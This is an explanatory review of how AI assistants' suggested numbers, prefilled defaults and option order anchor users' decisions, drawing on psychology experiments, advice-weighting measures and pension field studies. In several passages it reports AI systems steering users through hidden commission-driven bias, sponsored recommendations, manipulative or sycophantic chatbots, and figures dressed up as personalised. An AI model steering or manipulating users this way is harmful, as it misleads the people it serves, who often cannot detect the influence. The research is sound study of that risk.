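# Anchoring by AI Assistants: How Suggested Numbers, Defaults and First Options Shift Users' Decisions

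## What are anchors, defaults and first options, and why do they move people?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgements to drift toward a number they have just seen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, along with people's tendencies to leave default settings unchanged and to favour options at the top of a list. All three now occur in conversations with AI assistants, which are chat programs that run on large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained to produce text). An assistant suggests figures, fills in forms and lists options, and each of these can change what the user decides.

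An anchor is a number that a person sees before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement toward it. Suppose Ines and Paul are the same age, work for the same employer and each earn 50,000 a year. Each asks an AI assistant how much of their salary to save for retirement, and it suggests 6% to Ines and 12% to Paul. Ines finds 6% a little low and settles on 8%, while Paul finds 12% steep and settles on 10%. Their circumstances are identical, but Paul now saves 1,000 a year more than Ines because he was given a higher anchor.

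Now suppose the assistant also opens the employer's enrolment form and types its figure into the contribution box. If Ines presses "confirm" without changing it, she saves 6%. The figure is now a default, meaning the option that takes effect, or the value that stays in the field, if the user changes nothing. It is also still an anchor, because she has read it before deciding whether to edit it. The assistant might instead offer three rates and leave the choice open, showing Ines 6%, 9% and 12% and Paul 12%, 9% and 6%. The first option, meaning the one an assistant lists or shows before the others, is then 6% for Ines and 12% for Paul.

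Choice architecture is the way someone selects, orders, describes and presets options for the person choosing. Steering means presenting options in a way that makes people choose a particular one more often, whether or not anyone intends it, so an assistant can steer Paul toward 12% even if no designer wanted that. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much. The prefilled 12% is a nudge because Paul can type over it. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

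Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over correct evidence or over one's own correct judgement. Ines would have shown it if she had correctly worked out that she needed 10% and then dropped to 6% because the assistant said so. If the assistant put her money in a fund that differed from an available alternative only in its higher fee, she would hold a dominated option, which is one that leaves her worse off than an available alternative whatever the markets do.

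### How a number pulls an estimate

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a rigged wheel, marked from 0 to 100, that stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The median estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel numbers by 55, a ratio of about 0.36. Researchers call this ratio the anchoring index.

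People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same product in ascending order. That was too little time to finish the calculation, so the students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from the result. The median estimate was 2,250 in the group that started with the large numbers and 512 in the group that started with the small ones, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

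Half a century of follow-up work has left little doubt that the effect exists. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found that high and low anchors leave people's answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The effect stayed large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Researchers agree much less about why it happens. Four explanations have had serious support, and they imply different things about an assistant that suggests a number.

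Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this adjustment as a series of small steps, each followed by a check. Paul finds 12% implausible, so he takes off a point. He still finds 11% high, so he takes off another, and he stops at 10% because it seems all right. Ines climbs from 6% in the same way and stops at 8%. If both of them regard anything between 8% and 10% as plausible, each has stopped at the near edge of the same range, and the gap between their answers is the entire anchoring effect. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds another reason for adjusting too little. People who are unsure dislike giving extreme answers, and a long move away from the starting figure can feel like one.

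The loop is precise enough to write down. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, describe the distance a person has moved from the anchor after time *t* as follows:

adjustment(*t*) = ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × strength, while *t* < number × pause

adjustment(*t*) = number × strength, from then on

Here "strength" is the size of each step, "pause" is the time each step takes, "number" is how many steps the person takes before stopping, and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole step. Suppose Paul starts at 12%, moves down one percentage point at a time, needs two seconds per step and stops after two steps. He ends at 10% if nobody interrupts him, but if he is interrupted after three seconds, he has taken only one step and answers 11%. The general prediction is that people in a hurry stay closer to the anchor.

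Röseler and colleagues tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure that was either double or half the real one. Estimates after high anchors were about 1,570 km longer than estimates after low ones, and a two-minute limit made no significant difference to that gap. In another study, 368 people saw what they believed was a previous participant's answer to a question, such as the top speed of a house cat, and then had either seven seconds or unlimited time to respond. The hurried group answered in about four seconds on average and the others in about ten, but both anchored to much the same degree. Pooled across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

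This evidence has weaknesses. People with the two-minute limit on the river task did answer faster, but they barely reported feeling more hurried than anyone else. The other two studies replaced the usual typed answer with a visual scale or a choice between two alternatives, and anchoring mostly disappeared, which makes them weak tests of what strengthens it. One of them also had only 60 participants. Still, the two studies with clear anchoring effects agree with each other, and their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction until a deadline stops them. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may still adjust, but back and forth. Paul, for example, might drop from 12% to 7%, decide that is too low, and come back up to 9%.

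It is also unclear how often people adjust from a number that somebody else supplies. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich found that participants thinking aloud mentioned adjusting only when they had come up with the anchor themselves, for example by starting from the freezing point of water to guess that of vodka. Later researchers dropped the distinction. Röseler and co-authors (2024) repeated influential experiments on it with 657 people and found that neither kind of anchoring depended on mental load, on a warning about the effect, or on how much a person enjoys thinking. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that a higher mental load made anchoring stronger, as one would expect if moving away from an anchor takes effort. Nobody has reconciled the two conflicting results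 on mental load, though the metastudy had about three times as many participants.

For many years, the main rival to adjustment as an explanation was selective recall, which the literature calls "selective accessibility". *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates it with the question of whether Germany's mean annual temperature is above or below 20°C. To answer, a person tests the idea that it is 20°C by looking for memories that fit, which are mostly of summer. When the person then estimates the temperature, those memories come to mind most easily and raise the estimate. In the savings example, 12% might make Paul think of an uncle who lived to 97, while 6% might make Ines think of her rent.

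On this account, the anchor's pull should last as long as the memories stay fresh. It should also weaken if the person would have thought of the same facts anyway, and Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reported evidence of that. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, looked for the process in five experiments and found no sign of it. They also concluded that the standard test for it had a weak theoretical basis, which makes both the failures and the earlier successes somewhat less convincing. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. The metastudy's results fit it less well than they fit adjustment or the simpler idea that anchors pull hardest on people whose own knowledge is vague.

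Scale distortion is a different explanation, in which an anchor changes how large numbers feel but not people's beliefs about the thing they are estimating. A thousand pounds may seem a fair guess for a giraffe's weight, but to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds, it sounds enormous, so they guess lower. One finding that supports the theory is that an anchor shifts estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people first compare the anchor with the price of the camera or with the price of a GPS device. This is hard to explain by selective recall.

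If the scale-distortion theory is right, though, the most recent number on a scale should matter most. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. Participants first compared 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower, with 13 random numbers of metres from a kind of slot machine. They then estimated the objects' sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised estimates by about 234 metres. The number a person had dealt with immediately before an estimate had a small and unreliable effect, or none. Scale distortion remains possible, since participants could conceivably have remembered each anchor and let it distort the scale again, but it no longer looks like the main cause. The result also fits badly with numeric priming,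 the idea that simply seeing a number brings similar numbers to mind. Schley and Weingarten likewise found weak or absent effects for numbers that people see only in passing. A figure in the corner of the screen therefore probably has little effect, but one that someone has considered as a possible answer can still influence their estimate several questions later.

The remaining explanation is that people usually mention numbers for a reason, so listeners take them as hints. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of asking one group whether Elvis died before or after the age of 45 and another whether he died before or after 75. The second group guesses higher, which may be sensible, since the person asking might well have picked a number near the truth. The wheel of fortune was meant to rule out this explanation, because nobody should take a number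 from a wheel as a hint about the United Nations.

Inference explains only part of anchoring, since Bahník's slot machine shows that even random numbers can have a large effect. Still, Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, and sometimes none, when the anchor was random. The metastudy found that anchors have less effect when they are less informative about the right answer, and in its exploratory analyses, this and the anchor's extremity mattered most. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) reports a result that fits this pattern less well. The researchers told some online participants more than others about how the anchor had come about, expecting this to make the anchor easier to dismiss, but it affected those participants more.

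The wheel shows that a number can move people even when they have no good reason to rely on it, but it is probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in a chat window. An assistant's 12% looks like the considered answer to Paul's question, and the evidence about diagnostic anchors suggests it would influence him more than a number from a wheel, though that extra influence may be justified.

### Why people keep what is already filled in

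A default can influence people in any of the ways described above, but it also influences people who never form an estimate. Researchers usually propose three causes.

The most obvious reason people keep defaults is that changing them takes effort. Choosing a new value is often harder than entering it. Ines can replace a 6 with an 8 in a second, but deciding that 8 is the right number could take her all evening. Some people keep the default because they never notice that they have a choice.

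Defaults can also carry an implied recommendation. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing the policymaker more often made donation the default if they were willing to donate their own organs and thought others should too. Participants who were given a default took it as a sign of what the policymaker favoured and of what they themselves ought to do.

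A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a group for whom nobody had set a default. Those participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. It also found that, to people, a default of not enrolling seems closer to having no default than a default of enrolling does. By analogy, users should take a box prefilled with 12% as definite advice, but they might see a box showing 0% as blank.

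The third proposed cause is that a default sets the reference point from which people judge gains and losses. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Choosing an 8% pension contribution feels like giving up part of a future pension if the default is 12%, but like giving up part of this month's pay if the default is 6%.

These causes can operate together, and counting how many people kept the default will not separate them, but they respond to different changes. If effort is the reason, making the setting easier to change should weaken the default. If people treat the default as advice, ease will matter less than whether they trust whoever set it, and learning that a programmer put in 6% as a placeholder should remove the effect. A default that acts as a reference point could keep its influence in both cases. There is also disagreement about whether people who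 keep defaults are making a mistake. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that following a default can be at least partly rational, because the people who set defaults tend to choose them in ways that convey useful information. That is a good defence of an employee who keeps the rate chosen by a careful pension trustee, but a weaker defence of someone who keeps a number that nobody chose.

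When an AI product prefills a field, the value acts as both a default and an anchor. Yocco (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a column for interface designers, points out that the prefilled value also changes the task. In a hypothetical case, a user who sees $150 in a price field only has to decide whether that is close enough, instead of working out a price from scratch. Someone who would have said $120 unaided may then settle on $135. This follows the stopping rule in the adjustment account, where people stop adjusting once they reach an acceptable value.

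### Why earlier options get more attention

A similar rule can explain why the first option has an advantage. People generally read a list from the top, and comparing options takes effort. Someone who wants the best rate has to consider every line, but for most decisions most people only want a good enough option and can stop at the first one that passes. Suppose Ines and Paul would each accept any rate from 5% to 12%. All three of the assistant's options pass, so each takes the first one they read. She takes 6% and he takes 12%, though neither has been careless by their own standards.

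Readers who finish the list may still treat the first option differently. They see it before they have anything to compare it with, so they tend to judge the rest against it. A rate of 6%, for example, looks too low after 12%. When the options are numbers, the first one is therefore also an anchor. People also infer things from order, as they do from defaults. Many lists put the best match at the top, so a user may reasonably take the first option as the one the assistant recommends, even when the assistant has only sorted the rates from low to high.

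In recall tests, people often remember the beginning and end of a list best and the middle worst. Bahník saw a similar pattern in his experiment, where anchoring was stronger for early and late items than for those in between. On a screen, the user can look back, which somewhat protects the later options. When an assistant reads the options aloud, the last one is freshest in the user's memory, so being first may be less of an advantage.

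Yocco describes a broader version of the effect, in which an assistant that ranks options around a clear favourite also narrows the alternatives its user considers. Nothing on the list would then prompt Paul to ask about 15%, or about paying off his credit card before saving anything.

### What an assistant adds to a printed form

Everything so far applies to paper forms. Employers were printing example rates, pre-ticked boxes and ordered lists long before chatbots existed, but an assistant changes some of the conditions.

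An AI assistant answers in the user's own terms. When a form suggests 6%, the suggestion is clearly meant for everyone. But if Ines tells the assistant her age, her rent and her hope of retiring at 62, and the reply mentions all three before suggesting 6%, she will naturally assume that the figure depends on them. It may, but the assistant might also have suggested 6% whatever she typed and arranged her details around it, and she can't tell which from the reply. Either way, the number now looks informative about her situation, which seems to give anchors much of their strength.

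An assistant also gives reasons for its number. On the selective-recall account, a person who sees a bare number has to recall the supporting facts themselves, whereas an assistant supplies them. Paul reads that people are living longer and that early contributions have decades to grow. Both statements are true, but an equally true paragraph could have supported 6% by mentioning the need to keep cash for emergencies and clear debts first. Yocco warns that users who see a recommendation before the underlying data then pay more attention to whatever supports it. Unlike a printed rate, the assistant's reasons give Paul claims he can check and dispute, but that helps only if he does so.

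Everyone gets the same form, so a union official or a journalist can read one copy and know what the whole workforce saw. An assistant can suggest different numbers to different users. Sometimes it should, since a 25-year-old and a 58-year-old need different advice. But Ines and Paul had identical circumstances, and they would find out that their numbers differed only if one of them mentioned it to the other.

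An assistant might instead give nearly everyone the same figure, and a popular assistant reaches far more people than any employer's form. When a million people misjudge their savings rate independently, some save too much and others too little, so the errors partly cancel. A shared anchor pushes them all in the same direction. If it led a million people on Ines's salary to save one percentage point too little, each would be short by 500 a year, which few would notice, but their combined shortfall would be 500 million a year.

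## How can anchoring be told apart from taking good advice?

When Paul moves his savings rate toward an assistant's 12%, he may be making a mistake or learning something. Moving toward a number is an error only if the person gives it more weight than it deserves. Any movement toward a random number is therefore a mistake, but a careful actuary's figure deserves a lot of weight, and ignoring it would usually lead to a worse answer. To tell anchoring from taking good advice, researchers need a measure of how far people moved and a standard for how far they should have moved.

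### Measuring the movement

The anchoring index compares groups that saw different numbers:

anchoring index = (typical answer after high anchor − typical answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that answers differed by as much as the anchors did. The index was about 0.36 for the 1974 wheel-of-fortune experiment. For Ines and Paul, it is (10 − 8) / (12 − 6), or about 0.33. Because the index describes groups, different individual behavior can produce the same value. If 36% of people copied the anchor and everyone else ignored it, the average answers would give an index of 0.36, just as they would if everyone had moved 36% of the way to the anchor.

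Weight of advice describes one person at a time, provided that the person makes an estimate before seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Ines first works out that she needs 10%, then reads the assistant's 6% and settles on 8%. Her weight of advice is (8 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.5. If her first answer had also been 6%, the formula would divide by zero. If it had been 6.1%, a trivial change of mind would produce a huge value. Researchers often deal with such cases by cutting off everything below 0 or above 1, though this can mask the true size of the effect, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point out. They studied pathologists who used an AI's estimates, and they chose a normalised version that always falls between 0 and 1:

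normalised weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. With an initial answer of 10% and advice of 6%, the two measures compare as follows.

| Ines's final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 8% (halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6% (copies the advice) | 1 | 1 |
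| 4% (overshoots) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 12% (moves away) | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, Ines moves away from the advice, but the normalised measure still counts her as having moved a quarter of the way toward it. The measure also counts ordinary inconsistency as movement toward the advice. If she ignores the advice but happens to answer 9% or 11% the second time, her ordinary weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero, while her normalised weights average about 0.21. This matters for any study that leaves a long gap between the two answers, as the pathology experiment did.

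The average weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their first answers. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to very close or very distant advice than to advice in between. Advice can also make people surer of the answer they already had, which can't be detected by measuring how much their answers change.

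### How much weight a number deserves

A standard is easiest to derive for a question with a right answer. Suppose Paul wants to know what his flat would sell for, in thousands. He makes a guess, the AI makes another, and he combines them by giving the AI's number a weight of *w*:

combined estimate = (1 − *w*) × Paul's estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

Assume that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and independent, meaning that Paul's error is no guide to the AI's. Let *U* be the variance (the average squared error) of the user's estimates and *A* the variance of the AI's. The variance of the combined estimate is then:

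(1 − *w*)² × *U* + *w*² × *A*

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −2(1 − *w*)*U* + 2*wA* = 0. Rearranging gives the weight that the AI's number deserves:

*w* = *U* / (*U* + *A*)

Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical error) is 20 for Paul and 10 for the AI. Paul should then give the AI's number a weight of 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If he guesses 200 and the AI says 230, his best estimate is 224. If he goes only halfway, to 215, he is underusing the advice. If he always went halfway, his typical error would be about 11.2, compared with 8.9 at the best weight and 10 if he copied the AI.

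Moving halfway toward advice is correct only when the advice and the person's own estimate are equally accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as the rational weight for independent advice and about 30% as the weight people typically give it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes this shortfall as a standard finding and offers as one explanation that people anchor on their own first estimate. Anchoring can therefore make people use advice too little as well as too much. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) reports that people tend to average their own answer with a machine's. Someone who always did this would underweight an excellent AI and greatly overweight a useless one.

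Useless advice provides the clearest test, because people should give it no weight. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants moved toward advice even though they had been told it was useless. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for people who had used the advice on purpose, and it did not depend on the quality of the advice. Schultze's earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, found the same effect with numbers that participants believed a computer had generated at random. Advice can therefore shift people's answers even when it contains no information that would justify the shift. When the advice is good, though, the same effect could bring someone who would otherwise underuse it closer to the right answer.

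The benchmark also shows how a sensible user can still be steered. Suppose the AI's valuations are all 10 too high, perhaps because its operator earns a commission on sales or because of an unnoticed flaw. It now tells Paul 240 instead of 230. He gives that figure the same weight of 0.8 and arrives at 232, which is 8 higher than before. In general, a hidden shift moves the decision by *w* times the shift, so it has more effect the more the user rightly trusts the source. If the AI's standard deviation were 40, the right weight would be only 0.2, and the same shift would move Paul's decision by 2.

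Paul has no easy way to notice the shift. Even with it, his typical error is about 12, well below the 20 he would have alone, so he would conclude from experience that the AI is helping. If he knew that its figures might be 10 too high or 10 too low, the best weight to give them would drop to 400 / (400 + 100 + 100), or about 0.67, so he should still rely heavily on them.

If Paul and the AI have studied the same property listings, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the AI's estimate in this example rises from 0.8 to 1, because Paul's guess adds no information to the AI's. Some questions also have no true value. How much Paul should save depends partly on how much he would enjoy spending the money now, so the formula can't be used to work out how far he should move toward the AI's suggestion.

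### Is it a bias to believe what you are told?

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of anchoring on an AI, ran into this difficulty. It models a person choosing between two answers. A rational person multiplies together the odds from prior belief, the evidence and the AI's answer. An anchored person gives the AI too much influence, which the model represents by raising the AI's odds to a power, β, greater than 1. However, the experiments measured only how often people agreed with the AI.

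In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students had passed a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases for which that was true. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, so that it was right only 58.3% of the time. On the reversed cases, workers disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The researchers concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from the anchor.

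The second experiment had 479 participants and an AI that was right in 60% of cases. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's predictions under different time limits. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. But when the AI was wrong and unsure, people working alone got 61.8% of cases right, while the groups with AI got 36% to 44%.

Collins objects that participants had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had said it was 85% accurate and the practice cases confirmed this. He also points out that when the AI was right, the AI groups did better than people working alone, as one would expect if the groups were using it as information.

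In the researchers' model, the estimated bias depends on how accurate workers thought the AI was. An AI that is right 85% of the time provides odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, in favour of its answer. Suppose a worker's own reading of a file favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts "pass". A worker who believes the 85% figure should answer "pass", because 5.7 outweighs 3. At the true accuracy of 58.3%, the AI's odds are only 1.4 to 1, and the worker should stay with "fail". To give the AI's answer as much weight as the believer did, β must be about 5 if we assume that workers knew the true accuracy, but only 1, which means no bias, if we assume that they believed the 85% figure.

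Collins's objection therefore shows that agreement with a wrong AI does not prove anchoring. It does not directly explain why the same workers, with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, disagreed with it more when they had longer to think. But a rational person might also do this, because ten seconds is barely enough to read a file, so a rushed worker's own judgement is poorer and the AI's deserves more weight. The statistical evidence for the effect of time was also weak. The estimate was about one percentage point per second, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, and Röseler and colleagues found no such pattern for ordinary anchors in their experiments on time pressure.

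Even if participants reasoned well from the false claim about accuracy, it still harmed them by leading them to give up correct answers. Collins is mostly right that whatever made participants follow bad advice less also made them follow good advice less. As a partial exception, participants who could see whether the AI's confidence was high or low did somewhat better when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the other AI groups.

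Collins goes further and argues that people usually give AI too little weight. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI typically did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. That result could come from relying on the AI too little or from relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to separate these two explanations in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They reject the common standard that people should follow an AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, because nobody knows at the time which it is. Their standard is how well a rational person could have chosen between the AI's answer and their own with the information available.

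Suppose that always following the better of the two sources gives 60% accuracy, that an ideal chooser would reach 80%, and that real users reach 64% while following the AI in 70% of disagreements. An ideal chooser who also had to follow the AI in 70% of disagreements might reach 76%. Users would then lose 4 points by relying on the AI too much or too little, and 12 points by failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling them to trust the AI less could recover at most 4 points.

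### Designs that isolate the pull

To isolate a number's effect, researchers have to change only the number. An assistant could give every user the same paragraph about life expectancy, debt and emergency savings, then recommend 6% or 12% at random. Any systematic difference between the two groups would come from the number. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did something similar with words in *First Impressions*. They reversed the opinions in Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews but kept the sentence structure, so that a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other.

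Randomly assigning the assistant's suggested figure shows how much influence whoever sets it has over users' decisions. It does not by itself show that users made a mistake, because they may reasonably assume that the assistant chose the figure with care. To separate anchoring from taking advice, researchers could tell half of the users that the figure was random. Suppose that raising the suggested savings rate from 6% to 12% increases the rate users choose by 3 percentage points among those who weren't told and by 1 point among those who were. If users believed the disclosure, the 1 point is anchoring, because a random figure gave them no reason to save more, and the other 2 points come from treating the figure as advice.

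Even then, nobody can say whether a particular user chose badly, since Ines may have good reasons to save 6%. Testing with a dominated option, such as the fund with the needlessly high fee, avoids this problem. No preference or private knowledge can justify choosing it, so any extra purchases after an assistant recommends it are errors. Researchers have already tested AI advice with such a fund. But an obviously worse option is easier to spot than a mildly unsuitable one, so this design may understate how much assistants steer ordinary choices.

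A group that receives no advice shows what people would have done without it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Average donations were £25.8 among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.3 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.4 among those who discussed it with nobody. None of the differences were statistically significant. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, so a study that measured only these ratings would have suggested a large difference in influence.

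The result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it first appears. The comparison between AI advice and no advice only weakly favoured no effect. Averages can also hide changes, since an assistant that drew generous people down and mean people up could leave the group's average the same. The researchers could have tested for this by randomly varying the amount the assistant suggested. When ChatGPT named a figure in these conversations, it suggested £36.7 on average, but when the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Testing the assistant without users would therefore have measured a figure that users rarely heard.

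It also helps to compare users' decisions with the results they would have got by always copying the AI. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand, and each physician handled one case without AI. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have given only 31.8%. Unaided physicians did so 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly lower. Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, so the recommendation did attract them. But when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment that was better.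 Researchers who counted only exact copying would have missed this, and those who measured movement toward the AI's recommendation might have mistaken it for harmful anchoring.

The timing of researchers' questions also matters. Measuring weight of advice requires a first estimate, but giving one may commit people to it and make them resist the advice. Maier and colleagues asked the advised groups for an initial preference but let the control group decide straight away, so the groups differed in more than the advice. An audit could ask only half of its users for a first estimate and check whether the results differ. Wang and colleagues asked for judgements three times: after a product description, after either an AI summary or customer reviews, and after the other of the two. They randomised the order of the two sources and found that this order mattered most. The first source acted as an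 anchor, which reviews could later displace but AI summaries could not.

Following a decision for longer shows whether people stand by it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) recorded whether participants picked a sponsored book, and then whether they kept it or took a $1 bonus instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the $1 again. Someone who gives up the book at that point probably would not have wanted it without the steering, but someone who keeps it may either like it or not care enough to switch. The equivalent for a savings rate would be to tell Ines how the assistant had picked 6%, let her revise it, and check her rate again a year later.

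### Why asking users is not enough

People can only guess whether the assistant influenced them, so asking them, though much easier, would not reliably measure the effect. The effect of the anchor on Ines is the difference between what she chose after seeing 6% and what she would have chosen after seeing 12%, and she knows only the first.

People often misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. In the sponsored-book experiment, most participants did not notice any steering. People can also overestimate an AI's influence. Maier and colleagues' participants said that the AI had changed their minds more than human advisers had, but their donations showed no such difference.

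Reported awareness can also stay the same when behaviour changes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against manipulative chatbots, and one that intervened at the relevant moment reduced compliance without a measurable rise in reported awareness. In exploratory analyses, people who trusted AI more complied more and reported less awareness, so a survey might miss the users the chatbot influenced most. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the reverse. Detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

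Eder (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that participants could tell when an AI had built their personal circumstances into its argument and acknowledged its influence, but such arguments still moved them more. Self-reports are therefore useful for learning what people noticed, but measuring how far an assistant moved them requires comparing their choices.

### How flexible analysis can produce any answer

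Even a well-designed experiment leaves researchers with many decisions, and if they make them after seeing the data, they can find an effect that isn't there. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrated the problem by testing whether LLMs themselves anchor. She combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. This produced 2,430 versions of the same experiment, each defensible on its own. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning that answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1, compared with a typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. By choosing which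 versions to report, a researcher could have concluded that LLMs anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or move away from the anchor. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also found large differences between six LLMs, with occasional reversals in one of them.

These experiments had no human users, so they do not show how much people anchor on an assistant's figures. But researchers studying an assistant's influence face many of the same choices about models and prompts. They also face choices about people, such as whether to clip extreme weights of advice and what to do with users whose first answer matched the AI's. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For tests of AI systems, she recommends that researchers record the exact model version and the full prompts, and disclose how many other versions they tried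 first. She also advises keeping the complete inputs and outputs, because a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name.

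## How much do anchors and defaults change real financial decisions?

In most anchoring experiments, researchers record a single answer within minutes. People make pension contributions and credit card payments with their own money, and they can change the amount the next month or make up for it elsewhere. Researchers have followed decisions like these for months or years, without any AI involved. In several of the studies, a number or a default clearly changed what people chose at first but had much less effect on how much they ended up saving or owing.

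### One extra sentence in a pension email

The field test closest to an assistant suggesting a savings rate is in *Small Cues Change Savings Choices* (Choi, Haisley and colleagues, 2017). The researchers worked with a large American technology company that was emailing employees about its 401(k), a common US workplace retirement account. Every email explained how much the company would add to an employee's contributions and how to change the contribution rate. The researchers randomly chose some employees to receive an extra sentence or two in their emails.

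In November 2009, 968 employees read in an email that they could, for example, increase their contribution rate by 1% of their income. They also read that 1% was "just an example" and that they shouldn't take it as advice. A control group of 973 similar employees received the email without those sentences. Both groups raised their contributions, but the group that had read about 1% raised theirs by less. The gap was widest after eleven weeks, at 1.4% of income. It disappeared when the company paid annual bonuses in March, then returned, and was still detectable eleven months after the email.

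So a suggestion to save more led people to save less than they would have without it. The email was already a powerful reminder even without the suggestion. Among control employees who had been at the company since January 2008, the average contribution rate rose from 8.4% of income to 10.7% by the next payday, so 1% was a low anchor by comparison.

A year later, the researchers tried suggested increases of 3%, 10% and 20%, each with about 560 employees. The suggestions had little effect on contributions for over four months. After the March 2011 bonus, all three groups began contributing more than the control group, with average differences of 1.1%, 1.1% and 1.0% of income up to early September. On a salary of 50,000, that is roughly 500 a year. But the 20% suggestion raised contributions no more than the 3% one. An anchoring index that compares only those two groups is therefore about zero,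 even though both numbers raised saving compared with no number. The high anchors also seem to have discouraged some people at first. Before the bonus, the share of employees who had changed their rate was up to 8 percentage points lower than in the control group.

The largest rise in the study, 2.9% of income, came from a different kind of sentence, which told employees they could contribute up to 60% of their income in any pay period. Choi and colleagues call this a "savings threshold" because it refers to a real rule of the plan. The rise appeared only among employees on course to contribute less than $2,500 that year, and it had mostly faded by late January. Within every group, the effect came from people whose contribution rate was 0% or 1% when the email arrived.

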